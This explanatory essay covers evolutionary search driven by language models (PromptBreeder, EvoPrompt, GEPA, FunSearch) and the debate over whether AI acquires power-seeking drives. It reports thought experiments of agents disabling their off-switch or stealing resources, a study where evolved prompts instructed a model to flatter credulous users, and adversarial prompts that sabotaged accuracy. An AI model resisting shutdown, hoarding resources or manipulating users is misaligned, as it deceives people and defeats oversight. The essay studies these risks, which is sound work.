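# Evolutionary search driven by language models, from PromptBreeder to AlphaEvolve, and whether it selects for acquisitive AI

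## Evolutionary search, and the claim that drives for power come from evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for good solutions to a problem by imitating natural selection. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, scores them, makes altered copies of the better ones and starts again with the copies. Computer scientists began using the idea for engineering in the 1950s and 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg used it to tune airfoil designs, and John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented the most prominent variety, the genetic algorithm. For decades, the programs altered solutions at random, such as by flipping a bit or swapping the ends of two strings.

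Since 2022 researchers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots, for that job, because they can rewrite a candidate partly based on its purpose. The results range from PromptBreeder, which evolves the instructions people give to a language model, to AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole files of computer code. Other researchers have begun to evolve AI agents in the same way.

This work bears on an older dispute about the risks of AI. One side holds that the drive for power comes from natural selection, and that machines have no reason to share it because people design them. If that is right, using evolution to build AI might produce the same drive. The other side holds that machines could seek power without having evolved, because power is useful for almost any goal. What either view implies for evolved software depends on what the evolution selects.

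### One generation by hand

The population is the set of candidates that a search keeps at one time. An evaluator, or fitness function, scores each candidate. Selection makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to become parents. Mutation produces a child by changing a copy of one parent, while crossover combines pieces of two.

Melanie Mitchell's textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* has an example small enough to follow on paper. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, and the evaluator counts the ones, so the perfect candidate is 11111111. The search starts with four random strings.

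| Candidate | String | Score | Chance of selection per draw | Expected number of draws in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 2/12 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 6/12 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 3/12 | 1 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. In Mitchell's example, four spins pick B and D as the first pair of parents and B and C as the second. By chance, A is not picked and leaves no children. Each pair then has a 70% chance of crossing over. B and D cross over after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C don't cross over, so their children start as copies of them. Every bit then has a small chance of flipping. One flip turns 10110100 into 10110000, and another turns the copy of B into 01101110. The new population scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from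 3 to 3.5, even though the best string is gone.

All of that gain came from selection. The four chosen parents, counting B twice, have 16 ones between them, against 12 in the starting population. Crossover only moved ones from string to string, and both mutations turned a one into a zero. The search still needs mutation, because no string in the starting population has a one in the last place, so selection and crossover alone could never produce 11111111. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, reports Holland's description of mutation as insurance against the population losing a value permanently. But at the example's rate of one flip per thousand bits, a mutation would occur among four eight-bit strings only about once in thirty generations, and most mutations of a good string make it worse.

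A language model can make the changes in an evolutionary search. It is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and a prompt is the text it is given to continue or answer. If the prompt contains a piece of code and a request to make it faster, the model returns a changed copy of the code, and the change is much less likely to be nonsense than a random flip. The model is usually frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay the same while the search runs. The unit of selection is whatever the search copies, alters and scores, which can be a prompt, a single function or the code of an agent. A candidate's lineage is the chain of parents that connects it to the starting candidate.

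### Selection by score and selection by survival

Which traits spread in such a population? If selection is in proportion to score, and one ignores mutation and crossover for the moment, the arithmetic is short:

expected carriers in the next generation = carriers now × (average score of carriers ÷ average score of the population)

Only B has a one in the first position. B scores 6 and the average is 3, so the expected number of strings with that trait in the next generation is two. Mitchell points out that the formula applies to any subset of the strings. It would also apply to a population of agents, some of which hoard computing time. Hoarding would tend to spread if hoarders scored above average and to become rarer if they scored below it. If hoarding made no difference to the score, its frequency would drift randomly.

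This is task-score selection, in which a designer outside the population decides what earns a score, much as a dairy farmer decides which cows to breed. Nature has no such designer. Biologists define an organism's fitness by its chance of living to reproduce or by the number of its offspring. In survival selection, as in nature, a candidate leaves copies only by surviving and reproducing among rivals in a limited environment.

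The difference matters a great deal for traits like greed. In a computer whose memory is full of hundreds of small self-copying programs, a program that takes over its neighbours' memory and protects its own will leave more copies, whether or not anyone wanted such a program. Under survival selection, getting resources and avoiding destruction are nearly the same thing as success. Under task-score selection, they are at most a means to a higher score, and in many tasks, such as counting ones, they don't help at all.

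Real searches can fall between the two. Mitchell describes two experiments from the 1980s, run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, that show one way this happens. Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns three points, and if both defect, each earns one. If only one defects, the defector earns five and the other player gets nothing. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters that set its move for every possible outcome of the previous three rounds. In the first experiment, 20 strategies at a time played for points against eight fixed programs written by people. Most of the evolved strategies returned cooperation and punished defection, and the highest scorers exploited particular weaknesses in those eight programs.

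In the second experiment the strategies played one another, so each one's score depended on its rivals. Uncooperative strategies took over at first, because the few cooperators found no partners. After 10 to 20 generations the trend reversed, and strategies that rewarded cooperation and punished defection spread through the population. Axelrod assigned the scores in both experiments, but in the second the population was its own environment, as in nature. Competition alone was therefore not enough to make ruthless strategies win, though this is limited evidence because the strategies had only two moves and nothing to hoard.

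In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the point more generally, drawing on Peter Godfrey-Smith's work to argue that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Knowing that a system evolved is therefore not enough to conclude that it has the instincts of an evolved creature. One also has to know how the copies were made and what determined which of them lasted.

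### How an observer could tell

Talk of machines that "want" power goes wrong easily, so it helps to fix terms that someone could check from outside.

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and acts over many steps. A string of bits is not an agent, and neither is a function that sorts a list, however well it sorts. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, defines purpose as control of operations, guided by the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. Even a thermostat has a purpose by that standard. A persistent goal, by contrast, is an aim that a system keeps across steps and tasks and adapts its behaviour to serve. We can test for one by blocking the route the system has been taking, or giving it an unrelated task, and seeing whether it still works towards the same end. A thermostat fails this test because it runs the heating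 harder when a window is open but will not find a way to shut the window, and it carries nothing over to another job.

An acquisitive disposition is a tendency to gather resources, options or control beyond what a task requires. Suppose an agent is asked to book a train ticket, with a hundred euros and access to a calendar. Reading the calendar is part of the job, but if the agent also copies the passwords stored on the same machine, it has taken something it didn't need for the booking. A single case might be a mistake, so the observer should repeat the trial over several unrelated tasks, leave different things within reach (money, computing time, permissions), and make sure that taking them neither helps with the task nor raises the score. An agent that keeps taking them under those conditions has the disposition.

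The last condition excludes evaluator exploits, which are commonly confused with a general appetite for resources. An evaluator exploit, which many researchers call reward hacking, is a way to get a high score without doing what the designer wanted. For example, an agent may grab computing time because its evaluator happens to reward whoever uses the most. This may be harmful, but it need not reflect a general appetite.

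### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that drives for power come from evolution rather than from intelligence. Intelligence, he writes, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning comes with aims such as beating rivals and accumulating resources. He thinks that expecting the same of an intelligent machine confuses a circuit in one primate's brain with the nature of intelligence. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he adds that a system "designed rather than evolved" could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

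Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They write that intelligence no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. Both are adaptations that an animal can use in a fight, and in primates intelligence happened to help individuals gain social rank. Natural selection gave even the simplest nervous systems the goals of survival and reproduction. AI systems never went through that process, they argue, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

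LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the pursuit of dominance is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

The animals show that intelligence can exist without a desire for rank, so one does not guarantee the other. They give less support to the second half of the claim, that such drives come from selection, because elephants and orangutans are also products of natural selection and many of them do without dominance. Selection has given nearly every animal a more basic tendency to feed itself and stay alive. If evolved software inherits anything from the process that made it, it is more likely to inherit a tendency to secure resources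 and resist destruction. A desire to dominate, as in science fiction, would take a further step beyond that.

Pinker also observes that no AI program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. That was true in 2018 but not very informative, because the programs he had in mind captioned photographs and played games, and few of them had any opportunity to acquire anything.

His phrase "designed rather than evolved" does not clearly cover software that people design by evolving it. An article on the website Human Progress suggests how a defender of the claim can handle this case. It describes AI systems as domesticated because people decide which versions to keep, as they did with dogs and cattle, and keep the ones that are cooperative and safe. The article also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive conditions, where survival would determine which systems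 persist. A careful defender can therefore accept selection by task score, provided the score does not reward acquisitive behavior, and still expect trouble from selection by survival.

### The chess robot and the cup of coffee

The classic reply is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in early 2008. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which Omohundro means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A drive in this sense need not be a feeling or an instinct, and it needs no evolutionary history.

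*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the running example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot chooses all its actions by their expected results, just as it chooses its chess moves, and Omohundro argues that this is enough to produce each of its drives. It would act to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It would seek more computing power to improve its play, and money to buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives no weight to other people's interests, so theft would be as acceptable as purchase if it worked as well. The robot would even resist being made to play checkers as well, because that would mean less chess.

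In a 2008 talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that his argument applied equally to systems that used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He also argued that competition in nature tends to remove irrational behaviour because rivals exploit it, but that it acts only on weaknesses some rival is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove weaknesses that no one has yet found, so he thought it could reach directly the rationality that evolution approaches slowly.

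Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument with a simple errand. His *Scientific American* essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch. Russell writes that this concern for its own existence follows from the errand, and is neither innate nor something people put in. Russell (2017) gave the reason on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Like Pinker, he rejects the film plot in which a machine spontaneously turns evil, and the 2016 essay calls that theory silly.

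In 2019 Russell debated this with LeCun and Zador in an online exchange, available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Russell offered a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The agent is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A person switches the agent off with probability p, and the agent has a button that switches off the person.

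Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else can go wrong. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 − p on average, while pressing it is worth 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever p is above zero, even though the model contains no survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct as a statement about the model.

How far it applies to real machines depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, pressing the button carries no penalty. If pressing carries a penalty c in the same units, the best policy presses only when p is greater than c, so an agent that faces a 1% risk of being switched off and a 5% penalty leaves the person alone. But someone has to put that penalty into the objective, or the world has to supply it. The errand also ends, and once the coffee is on the table, the objective gives the robot no reason to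 guard its off-switch. The argument is stronger for goals that never finish, such as winning as many games as possible, which is the goal of Omohundro's robot.

A deeper objection is that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its makers defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a group at Utrecht University, argued this in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). A chess program searches only board positions, which don't include plugs, banks or people, so getting better at chess will not lead it to protect its plug. The objection holds for chess programs and for most of what evolutionary algorithms produce, but not for a system that models the world in which it runs and can act there. Russell's model places the off-switch and the button in the agent's world by construction, whereas for a real system someone has to find out whether they are there.

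Pinker answers differently, arguing that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence and that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody asking for coffee wants that. But by his own distinction between being smart and wanting something, a machine could understand what people want without acting on it. His definition of intelligence is also a premise Omohundro can use. If intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and money, computing power and continued operation are means to most goals, then a more intelligent system will be better at seeing their use.

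Omohundro and Russell both acknowledge some limits to this reply. Omohundro writes that the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which concedes that a designer can counteract them. Russell proposes doing so by building machines that aim to satisfy human values but remain uncertain what those values are. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the off-switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong, so it does better by allowing the switch-off. The incentive to resist therefore applies to planners with fixed objectives, and Russell does not think that every intelligent machine must be one.

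### What each side should expect of evolved software

Neither position holds that intelligence inherently includes a drive for power. They disagree about whether acquisitive behaviour requires such a drive, or whether a capable planner will arrive at it from an ordinary goal. The two views imply different predictions about software produced by an evolutionary algorithm.

| What the search produces | What decides which candidates are copied | If drives come from selection for survival | If drives come from planning |
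|---|---|---|---|
| A function that solves one problem | Task score | No drives | No drives, since it plans nothing |
| An agent that plans over many steps | Task score | No drives, unless the score rewards them | Resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown wherever these serve the goal, unless designers counteract them |
| A simple program that copies itself | Survival | Traits that seize space and resist deletion | No prediction, since it plans nothing |
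| An agent that plans over many steps | Survival | Drives | Drives |

The first and last rows cannot help decide between the two views, because both predict the same results there. For example, both predict that a search that evolves thousands of sorting functions will find none that seek power. The third row can show that selection for survival produces acquisitive behaviour without any intelligence. That would support half of what Pinker, LeCun and Zador believe, but it would not affect Omohundro's argument.

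Only the second row separates them. If agents that evolved purely for their scores on useful tasks began to collect money or permissions because these served their goals, with no evaluator rewarding it, then selection for survival could not be the only source of such behaviour. But an agent built on a language model also draws on what the model learned from human writing, which is full of people seeking money and power, so it might be repeating that pattern without having worked out that power is useful. A comparison would have to start from the same frozen model before any evolution and measure whether the behaviour increased along the lineage.

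A failure to find the behaviour would be just as hard to interpret. Omohundro wrote about sufficiently advanced systems, so an agent that cannot plan ten steps ahead does not test his argument. An agent in a sealed environment with nothing worth taking does not test it either.

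## Language models as the source of mutation, and the evolution of prompts

A string of bits can be changed at random because every string is a legal candidate. But changing a random symbol in a working program will usually stop it from running or make it do something quite different. Genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves programs, partly avoided this by having researchers choose by hand which functions and variables evolution could use for each new problem.

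In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random changes with a language model's edits. Their model had learned from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and attach a short message to each change, to predict the change from the file and the message. To mutate a program, the search gives the model the code and a vague message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model writes an edit that a programmer might have described that way.

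Lehman and colleagues compared mutation by a language model with random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They put up to five mistakes into it (four wrong variable names and a division by three), and a single mutation had to repair them all. Random mutation became exponentially less successful with each added mistake, because the chances of repairing each one multiply. If one mistake had a 1% chance of repair, two would have a chance of one in ten thousand. With all five mistakes, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts. The language model succeeded about as often with four wrong names as with one. Its success rate fell only with the fifth mistake, which was of a different kind, and even then it sometimes repaired all five.

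The main experiment evolved Python programs that build walking robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulated world. Each robot is a set of point masses joined by springs, some of which stretch and shrink in a fixed rhythm. The evaluator runs each program, puts its robot on flat ground and measures how far it travels in a fixed time.

Selection used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each type instead of a single overall winner. A grid sorted the robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells, and each cell held only the robot of that build that travelled farthest. In each round, the search picked an occupied cell at random, had the model edit the program there, and tested the resulting robot. The new robot took the cell for its own build if that cell was empty or if it travelled farther than the robot already there. Tall robots never competed with short ones, so unusual designs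 lasted long enough to lead to better ones.

Each run started from one crude hand-written program and tested 1,024,000 children. Most of the starting designs led to a nearly full grid, although the model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. After a first series of runs, Lehman and colleagues trained the model further on the edits whose results had entered the grid, and more of its later edits produced programs that ran.

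These runs selected for distance on flat ground, separately for each build. Robots from one starting design scored well through chaotic motion that seemed to work only on flat ground, so the researchers left them out of the project's later stages. Sodarace robots are not agents, since they sense nothing and their springs keep the same rhythm even when the robots are stuck against a wall.

Special training on code changes turned out to be unnecessary. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues put several parents one after another in a prompt, let an ordinary model continue the series, and used the continuation as the child. They tried this on Sodarace programs too, and it generally worked better with more parents in the prompt. A model can continue almost any kind of text this way, including instructions to a language model.

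### PromptBreeder

The wording of a prompt affects how well a model answers, often for no obvious reason, so people spend a lot of time trying variants. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, automated that work by using a single frozen model both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompts.

Each unit of selection consists of two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. The model gets the first task-prompt with a question and writes some working, then gets that working with the second task-prompt and writes the answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." In some runs, called few-shot, a unit also includes a few correct workings as examples. Runs without examples are called zero-shot.

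Two formulas describe the rewriting:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

In the first, P is a task-prompt and M is the mutation-prompt from the same unit. The plus sign joins the two texts end to end, and the model's output is the new task-prompt, P′. The second changes the mutation-prompt in the same way, using H, a "hyper-mutation prompt" that reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The search therefore changes how it makes changes, but only up to a point, because H is fixed and written by people.

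To start a run, the user describes the problem in a sentence. For each unit, the program picks a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model combines these with the problem description to write task-prompts. After that, one of nine operators, grouped into five classes, produces each new child. The last column of the table gives the share of children that outscored their parent in runs on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

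| Class of operator | How it makes a new prompt | Children better than parent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model rewrites the task-prompt, or writes a new one from the problem description | 12% |
| Mutation from many parents | The model continues a list of prompts from the population, or of past champions in the lineage | 11–26% |
| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation-prompt and applies it to the task-prompt at once | 23–42% |
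| Lamarckian mutation | The model sees correct workings and guesses the instruction that led to them | 6% |
| Crossover and shuffling | The program copies in another unit's task-prompt, or swaps the worked examples | no figure |

The lists of prompts leave out the scores because the model could not interpret them in early trials. One operator lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. Fernando and colleagues found that this false description made the model's suggestions more varied.

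Selection is a binary tournament. The population has 50 units, and a typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations. In each generation the program pairs the units at random and scores each one on a batch of 100 questions from the training set. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. Here is one match, with invented prompts and scores:

| | Unit 12 | Unit 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First task-prompt | Solve this in small steps. | Give the number. |
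| Second task-prompt | So the answer is | Write only the answer. |
| Mutation-prompt | Explain this as if to a child. | Make this funnier. |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 74 | 69 |

Unit 12 wins. Suppose the program draws hypermutation. The model gets H followed by "Explain this as if to a child" and returns "Explain this to a child in one sentence." It then gets that sentence followed by "Solve this in small steps" and returns "Do one little bit at a time." The new unit, with its new task-prompt and mutation-prompt, replaces unit 40. It has no score until the next generation, when it meets a random opponent. If it gets only 60 answers right, it will probably lose and be replaced too.

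A lead of five points is weak evidence that unit 12 is better. If each unit faces its own random batch, two equally good units at this level will differ by five points or more in nearly half of their matches. A good prompt has to win repeatedly before its descendants fill the population, and some poor prompts will survive by luck. For the same reason, some of the "better" children in the operator table scored higher only by chance.

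PromptBreeder doesn't score mutation-prompts directly. A mutation-prompt spreads when the task-prompts paired with it outscore others, so selection favours useful mutation-prompts only indirectly. The most successful one in a GSM8K run improved a task-prompt 24% of the time, and it was identical to the hyper-mutation prompt H except for the British spelling of "summarise". Part of the apparently evolved skill at rewriting therefore came from selecting among sentences that people had written.

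In 2023, PromptBreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K in the zero-shot setting with PaLM 2-L, a Google model. OPRO, a rival method, had reached 80.2% with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". PromptBreeder's winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION". It probably worked because the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and in textbooks the heading "Solution" comes just before a worked answer.

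On a hate-speech classification test, by contrast, the search evolved two long paragraphs of definitions and criteria, including advice to consider context and satire. They scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech".

Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, in smaller runs of 10 units and 200 evaluations, and nearly every removal lowered performance. Across the maths tests, the most useful part was the varied rewriting of the problem description at the start, before any selection. On the hate-speech test, when the description was only "Solve the Problem", accuracy was 81.6% with the full system and 64.6% without Lamarckian mutation. That operator has the lowest success rate in the table, but when the description gives almost no information, correct workings are the best clue to the task.

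### Two versions of EvoPrompt

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a simpler system, *EvoPrompt*, at the same time. Its rewriting instructions stay fixed, and it starts from prompts people have written for the task, plus some that a model generates.

The genetic version closely follows the procedure for bit strings. It picks two parents by the same roulette-wheel selection, and a language model combines them into one prompt and then alters the result. Once N prompts have produced N children, the best N of the combined group survive.

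The other version adapts differential evolution, a method for candidates that are lists of numbers. It makes a new candidate, y = a + F(b − c), by scaling the difference between two random candidates, b and c, by a factor F and adding the result to a third, a. Wherever b and c agree, their difference is zero, so y keeps the value from a.

Guo and colleagues turned this into instructions for editing text. Suppose the two random prompts are "Read the review and label its tone" and "Read the review and rate its mood" (an invented example). The model picks out the parts that differ and rewrites them, perhaps as "name the feeling in it". It works the new phrase into the best prompt in the population and crosses the result with another prompt (the "basic prompt"). Each prompt in the population takes a turn as the basic prompt, and the child competes only with that prompt for its place in the population.

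In the genetic version, all prompts compete for the same N places, so the descendants of one successful prompt can quickly fill the population. In the differential version, an unusual prompt with a low score keeps its place until its own child scores higher. That may be why the differential version did better when the starting prompts were poor.

Both versions were tested with GPT-3.5 on 22 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that earlier models found difficult. The differential version scored 3.5 points higher on average than the prompt "Let's think step by step", and up to 25 points higher on one task. The genetic version scored 2.5 points higher on average and up to 15 on one task. In a separate test, a smaller model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. It scored 75.6% when the search changed only the parts of the prompts that differed, and 69.9% when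 the search could rewrite everything.

### GEPA and the work of 2026

In these systems the rewriting model mostly gets no information about why a prompt failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supplies it. GEPA runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool use and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler error messages. A language model reads this record, identifies which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revision. If the revision does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

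GEPA chooses parents from a Pareto front. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten validation tasks, B solves three, including one that A fails, and C solves two that A also solves. GEPA drops C because A is at least as good on every task. It keeps B as a possible parent but picks A more often. On four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always used the best prompt as the parent.

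The evolved prompts read like notes from experience. The original prompt for one part of a question-answering system was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version takes up most of a page. It explains that the first search usually finds only one of the relevant documents, so the next query should target what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

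Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems.

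GEPA, the same loop that had produced the careful search instructions, was also run with the score reversed, so that it rewarded prompts for making the model fail. The prompts still had to contain everything the model needed for the task. One evolved prompt included stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the competition problems from 76% to 10%. Most of the wrong answers ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

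By 2026 prompt evolution was in commercial use. LinkedIn uses it for customer support, evolving prompts that cover tone, structure and the use of tools. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes business rules as hard constraints, so a prompt that breaks one gets a fitness of zero or is removed before selection.

Other projects change more than the prompt being improved. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) evolves prompts through mutation and crossover and also trains the model's weights with reinforcement learning. In *SePO* (2026) the population includes the agent that improves the prompts, though only its instructions change.

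Evolution may not be the best way to write prompts in the long run. *ESPO* (2026) identifies a fault it calls prompt bloat, in which the prompt keeps growing as each round adds rules and caveats. Its alternative treats choosing a prompt as a statistical estimation problem, and it had the highest average accuracy on every model tested. With one of those models, it beat GEPA by 56 points on GSM8K.

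### A prompt can carry a goal

A model reads its prompt before acting, so the prompt can set what the model pursues, even though the prompt alone is not an agent. An aim in one prompt can then pass to the prompts descended from it, much as a gene does.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, showed that selection can put such an aim in a prompt. They ran GEPA with deliberately wrong scores. In one setting, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The score rewarded agreement for users who trusted AI uncritically and a sensible reply for sceptical users. The evolved prompts explicitly told the model to work out which kind of user it had and to flatter the trusting ones. When the researchers had another model delete those lines, the flattery decreased and the quality of the replies rose.

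The model applies this aim to every new user and adapts it to the circumstances, so the aim has some of the marks of a persistent goal. But each trial was a single reply, so there was no later step at which someone could block the model's route and see whether it found another. The model also mostly dropped the aim when the sentences were removed, which suggests that the aim was in the text and not in the model.

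To get this result, the researchers explicitly asked for dishonest strategies in most runs. The models that wrote the revisions otherwise seemed to avoid proposing them, probably because of their safety training. A person reading the prompts can also miss some aims. In rare cases an evolved prompt produced the unwanted behaviour indirectly, and a prompt need not mention something the model already does unprompted.

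None of that involved resources, but the agents in two studies of "constitutions" can gather, give and steal them. A constitution here is a list of rules, in order of priority, that a group of language-model agents follows. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and Niranjani (2026) evolved constitutions for the welfare of a small simulated society. The best one eliminated conflict and scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote knowing the objective.

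Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) set two groups, Blue and Red, against each other in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*. Each group had three agents on a small grid, who collected wood, stone and gems for building projects and could also attack or rob the other group. Red started with hostile rules. Its score counted its own productivity and survival and subtracted only attacks on its own members, so it lost no points for robbing Blue. Over 30 generations Red evolved rules for productive building, and its results were almost uncorrelated with Blue's (0.09). The researchers got a real contest only after changing the score to Red's result minus Blue's.

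A second game gave a similar result. Each agent could pay money into a common pot, which grew by half before everyone shared it equally, and could also pay to punish others. Red began as a group of free-riders. When each side was rewarded for its own score, both ended at about 0.78, because Blue's punishments made some contribution worthwhile. When Red was rewarded only for keeping Blue's score low, Blue averaged 0.20.

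Evolution contributed less to the second result than it seems. That run started Red with rules designed for pure hostility, and Red's score was 0.82 in the first generation and 0.80 in the last. Selection preserved an aim that people had written rather than creating it. The evidence is also thin, since the main results come from single runs. Still, theft did not take over in the building game when the score gave no credit for harming the other side, even though it was available, carried no penalty and was in the opening rules.

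Mutation may have helped as well as selection, because a language model's edits, unlike random bit flips, lean towards some kinds of behaviour. When Red's only goal on the grid was to harm Blue, its hostility faded over the generations if each candidate played two test games, but lasted through all 30 generations if each played five. The researchers attribute the fading to noisy scores, which let the rewriting model drift back towards productive rules. The reluctance that Biddulph and Carroll encountered is a similar bias. Both biases happen to favour good behaviour, but those of a model with different training might not.

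Some of the text in an evolved prompt survives by chance. One of PromptBreeder's evolved prompts for addition and subtraction problems was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." It sounds greedy, but the model was only doing arithmetic and had no way to acquire money. In the few-shot runs, performance depended mostly on the worked examples, and many task-prompts drifted into nonsense, including one that was just a pair of dates.

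The score cannot filter out instructions that have no effect on the task. Suppose a mutation added "always keep a copy of any password you find" to a prompt for arithmetic. The score would not change, and the line might last for generations, harmless until someone used the prompt for an agent with access to real accounts. Prompts that accumulate useless text have more room for such lines. To remove useless text, Biddulph and Carroll had a model repeatedly cut parts of a finished prompt and keep the shorter versions that scored as well. This often shortened prompts considerably, and it would probably remove the password line too.

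PromptBreeder's mutation-prompts help shape the next generation. AlphaEvolve also evolves its mutation-prompts, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). A mutation-prompt that spread by making the model repeat it, regardless of the effect on the answers, would be a small case of survival selection. It would not spread far in PromptBreeder, because a mutation-prompt is copied only when its unit gets more questions right than its opponent. Fernando and colleagues point out that the system invents new ways of making mutants but no new ways of evaluating them, so nothing in the population can change how the program marks the answers.

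## FunSearch and the evolution of short programs

A program can be tested more directly than a prompt, which has an effect only through the model that reads it. A computer can run the program and measure its output, so users can search for results that they do not yet know and the model has not learned.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Nature, published online in December 2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used this approach to improve on the best known answers to several open problems in mathematics. Their Google DeepMind system, FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space"), evolves one short function inside a larger human-written program, which uses the function to construct an answer.

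### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in an n-dimensional grid whose coordinates can only be 0, 1 or 2. The cap set problem is to find the largest such set for a given n. Three points lie on a line if their values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, from 00 to 22. The points 10, 11 and 12 form a line, and so do 00, 12 and 21, because the grid wraps around at its edges.

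The card game Set is a four-dimensional version of the cap set problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that form a line. The largest collection of cards without such a line has 20 cards.

A computer can quickly check whether a set of points is a cap set, but finding large cap sets is hard. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1600 possibilities to search.

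The researchers wrote an evaluator, which returns the size of a cap set, and a skeleton, which builds the set one point at a time. The skeleton gives every point a priority and adds the highest-priority point. It then crosses out every point that would complete a line, and repeats until no points remain. Only the function that computes the priorities evolves, starting as a single line that returns zero for every point.

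This two-dimensional example runs the skeleton with an invented priority function that counts nonzero coordinates. The points 11, 12, 21 and 22 all have priority 2, and ties go to the lowest number.

| Step | Point added | Points newly crossed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 10 (on a line with 11 and 12) |
| 3 | 21 | 01 (with 11 and 21), 00 (with 12 and 21) |
| 4 | 22 | 02 (with 12 and 22), 20 (with 21 and 22) |

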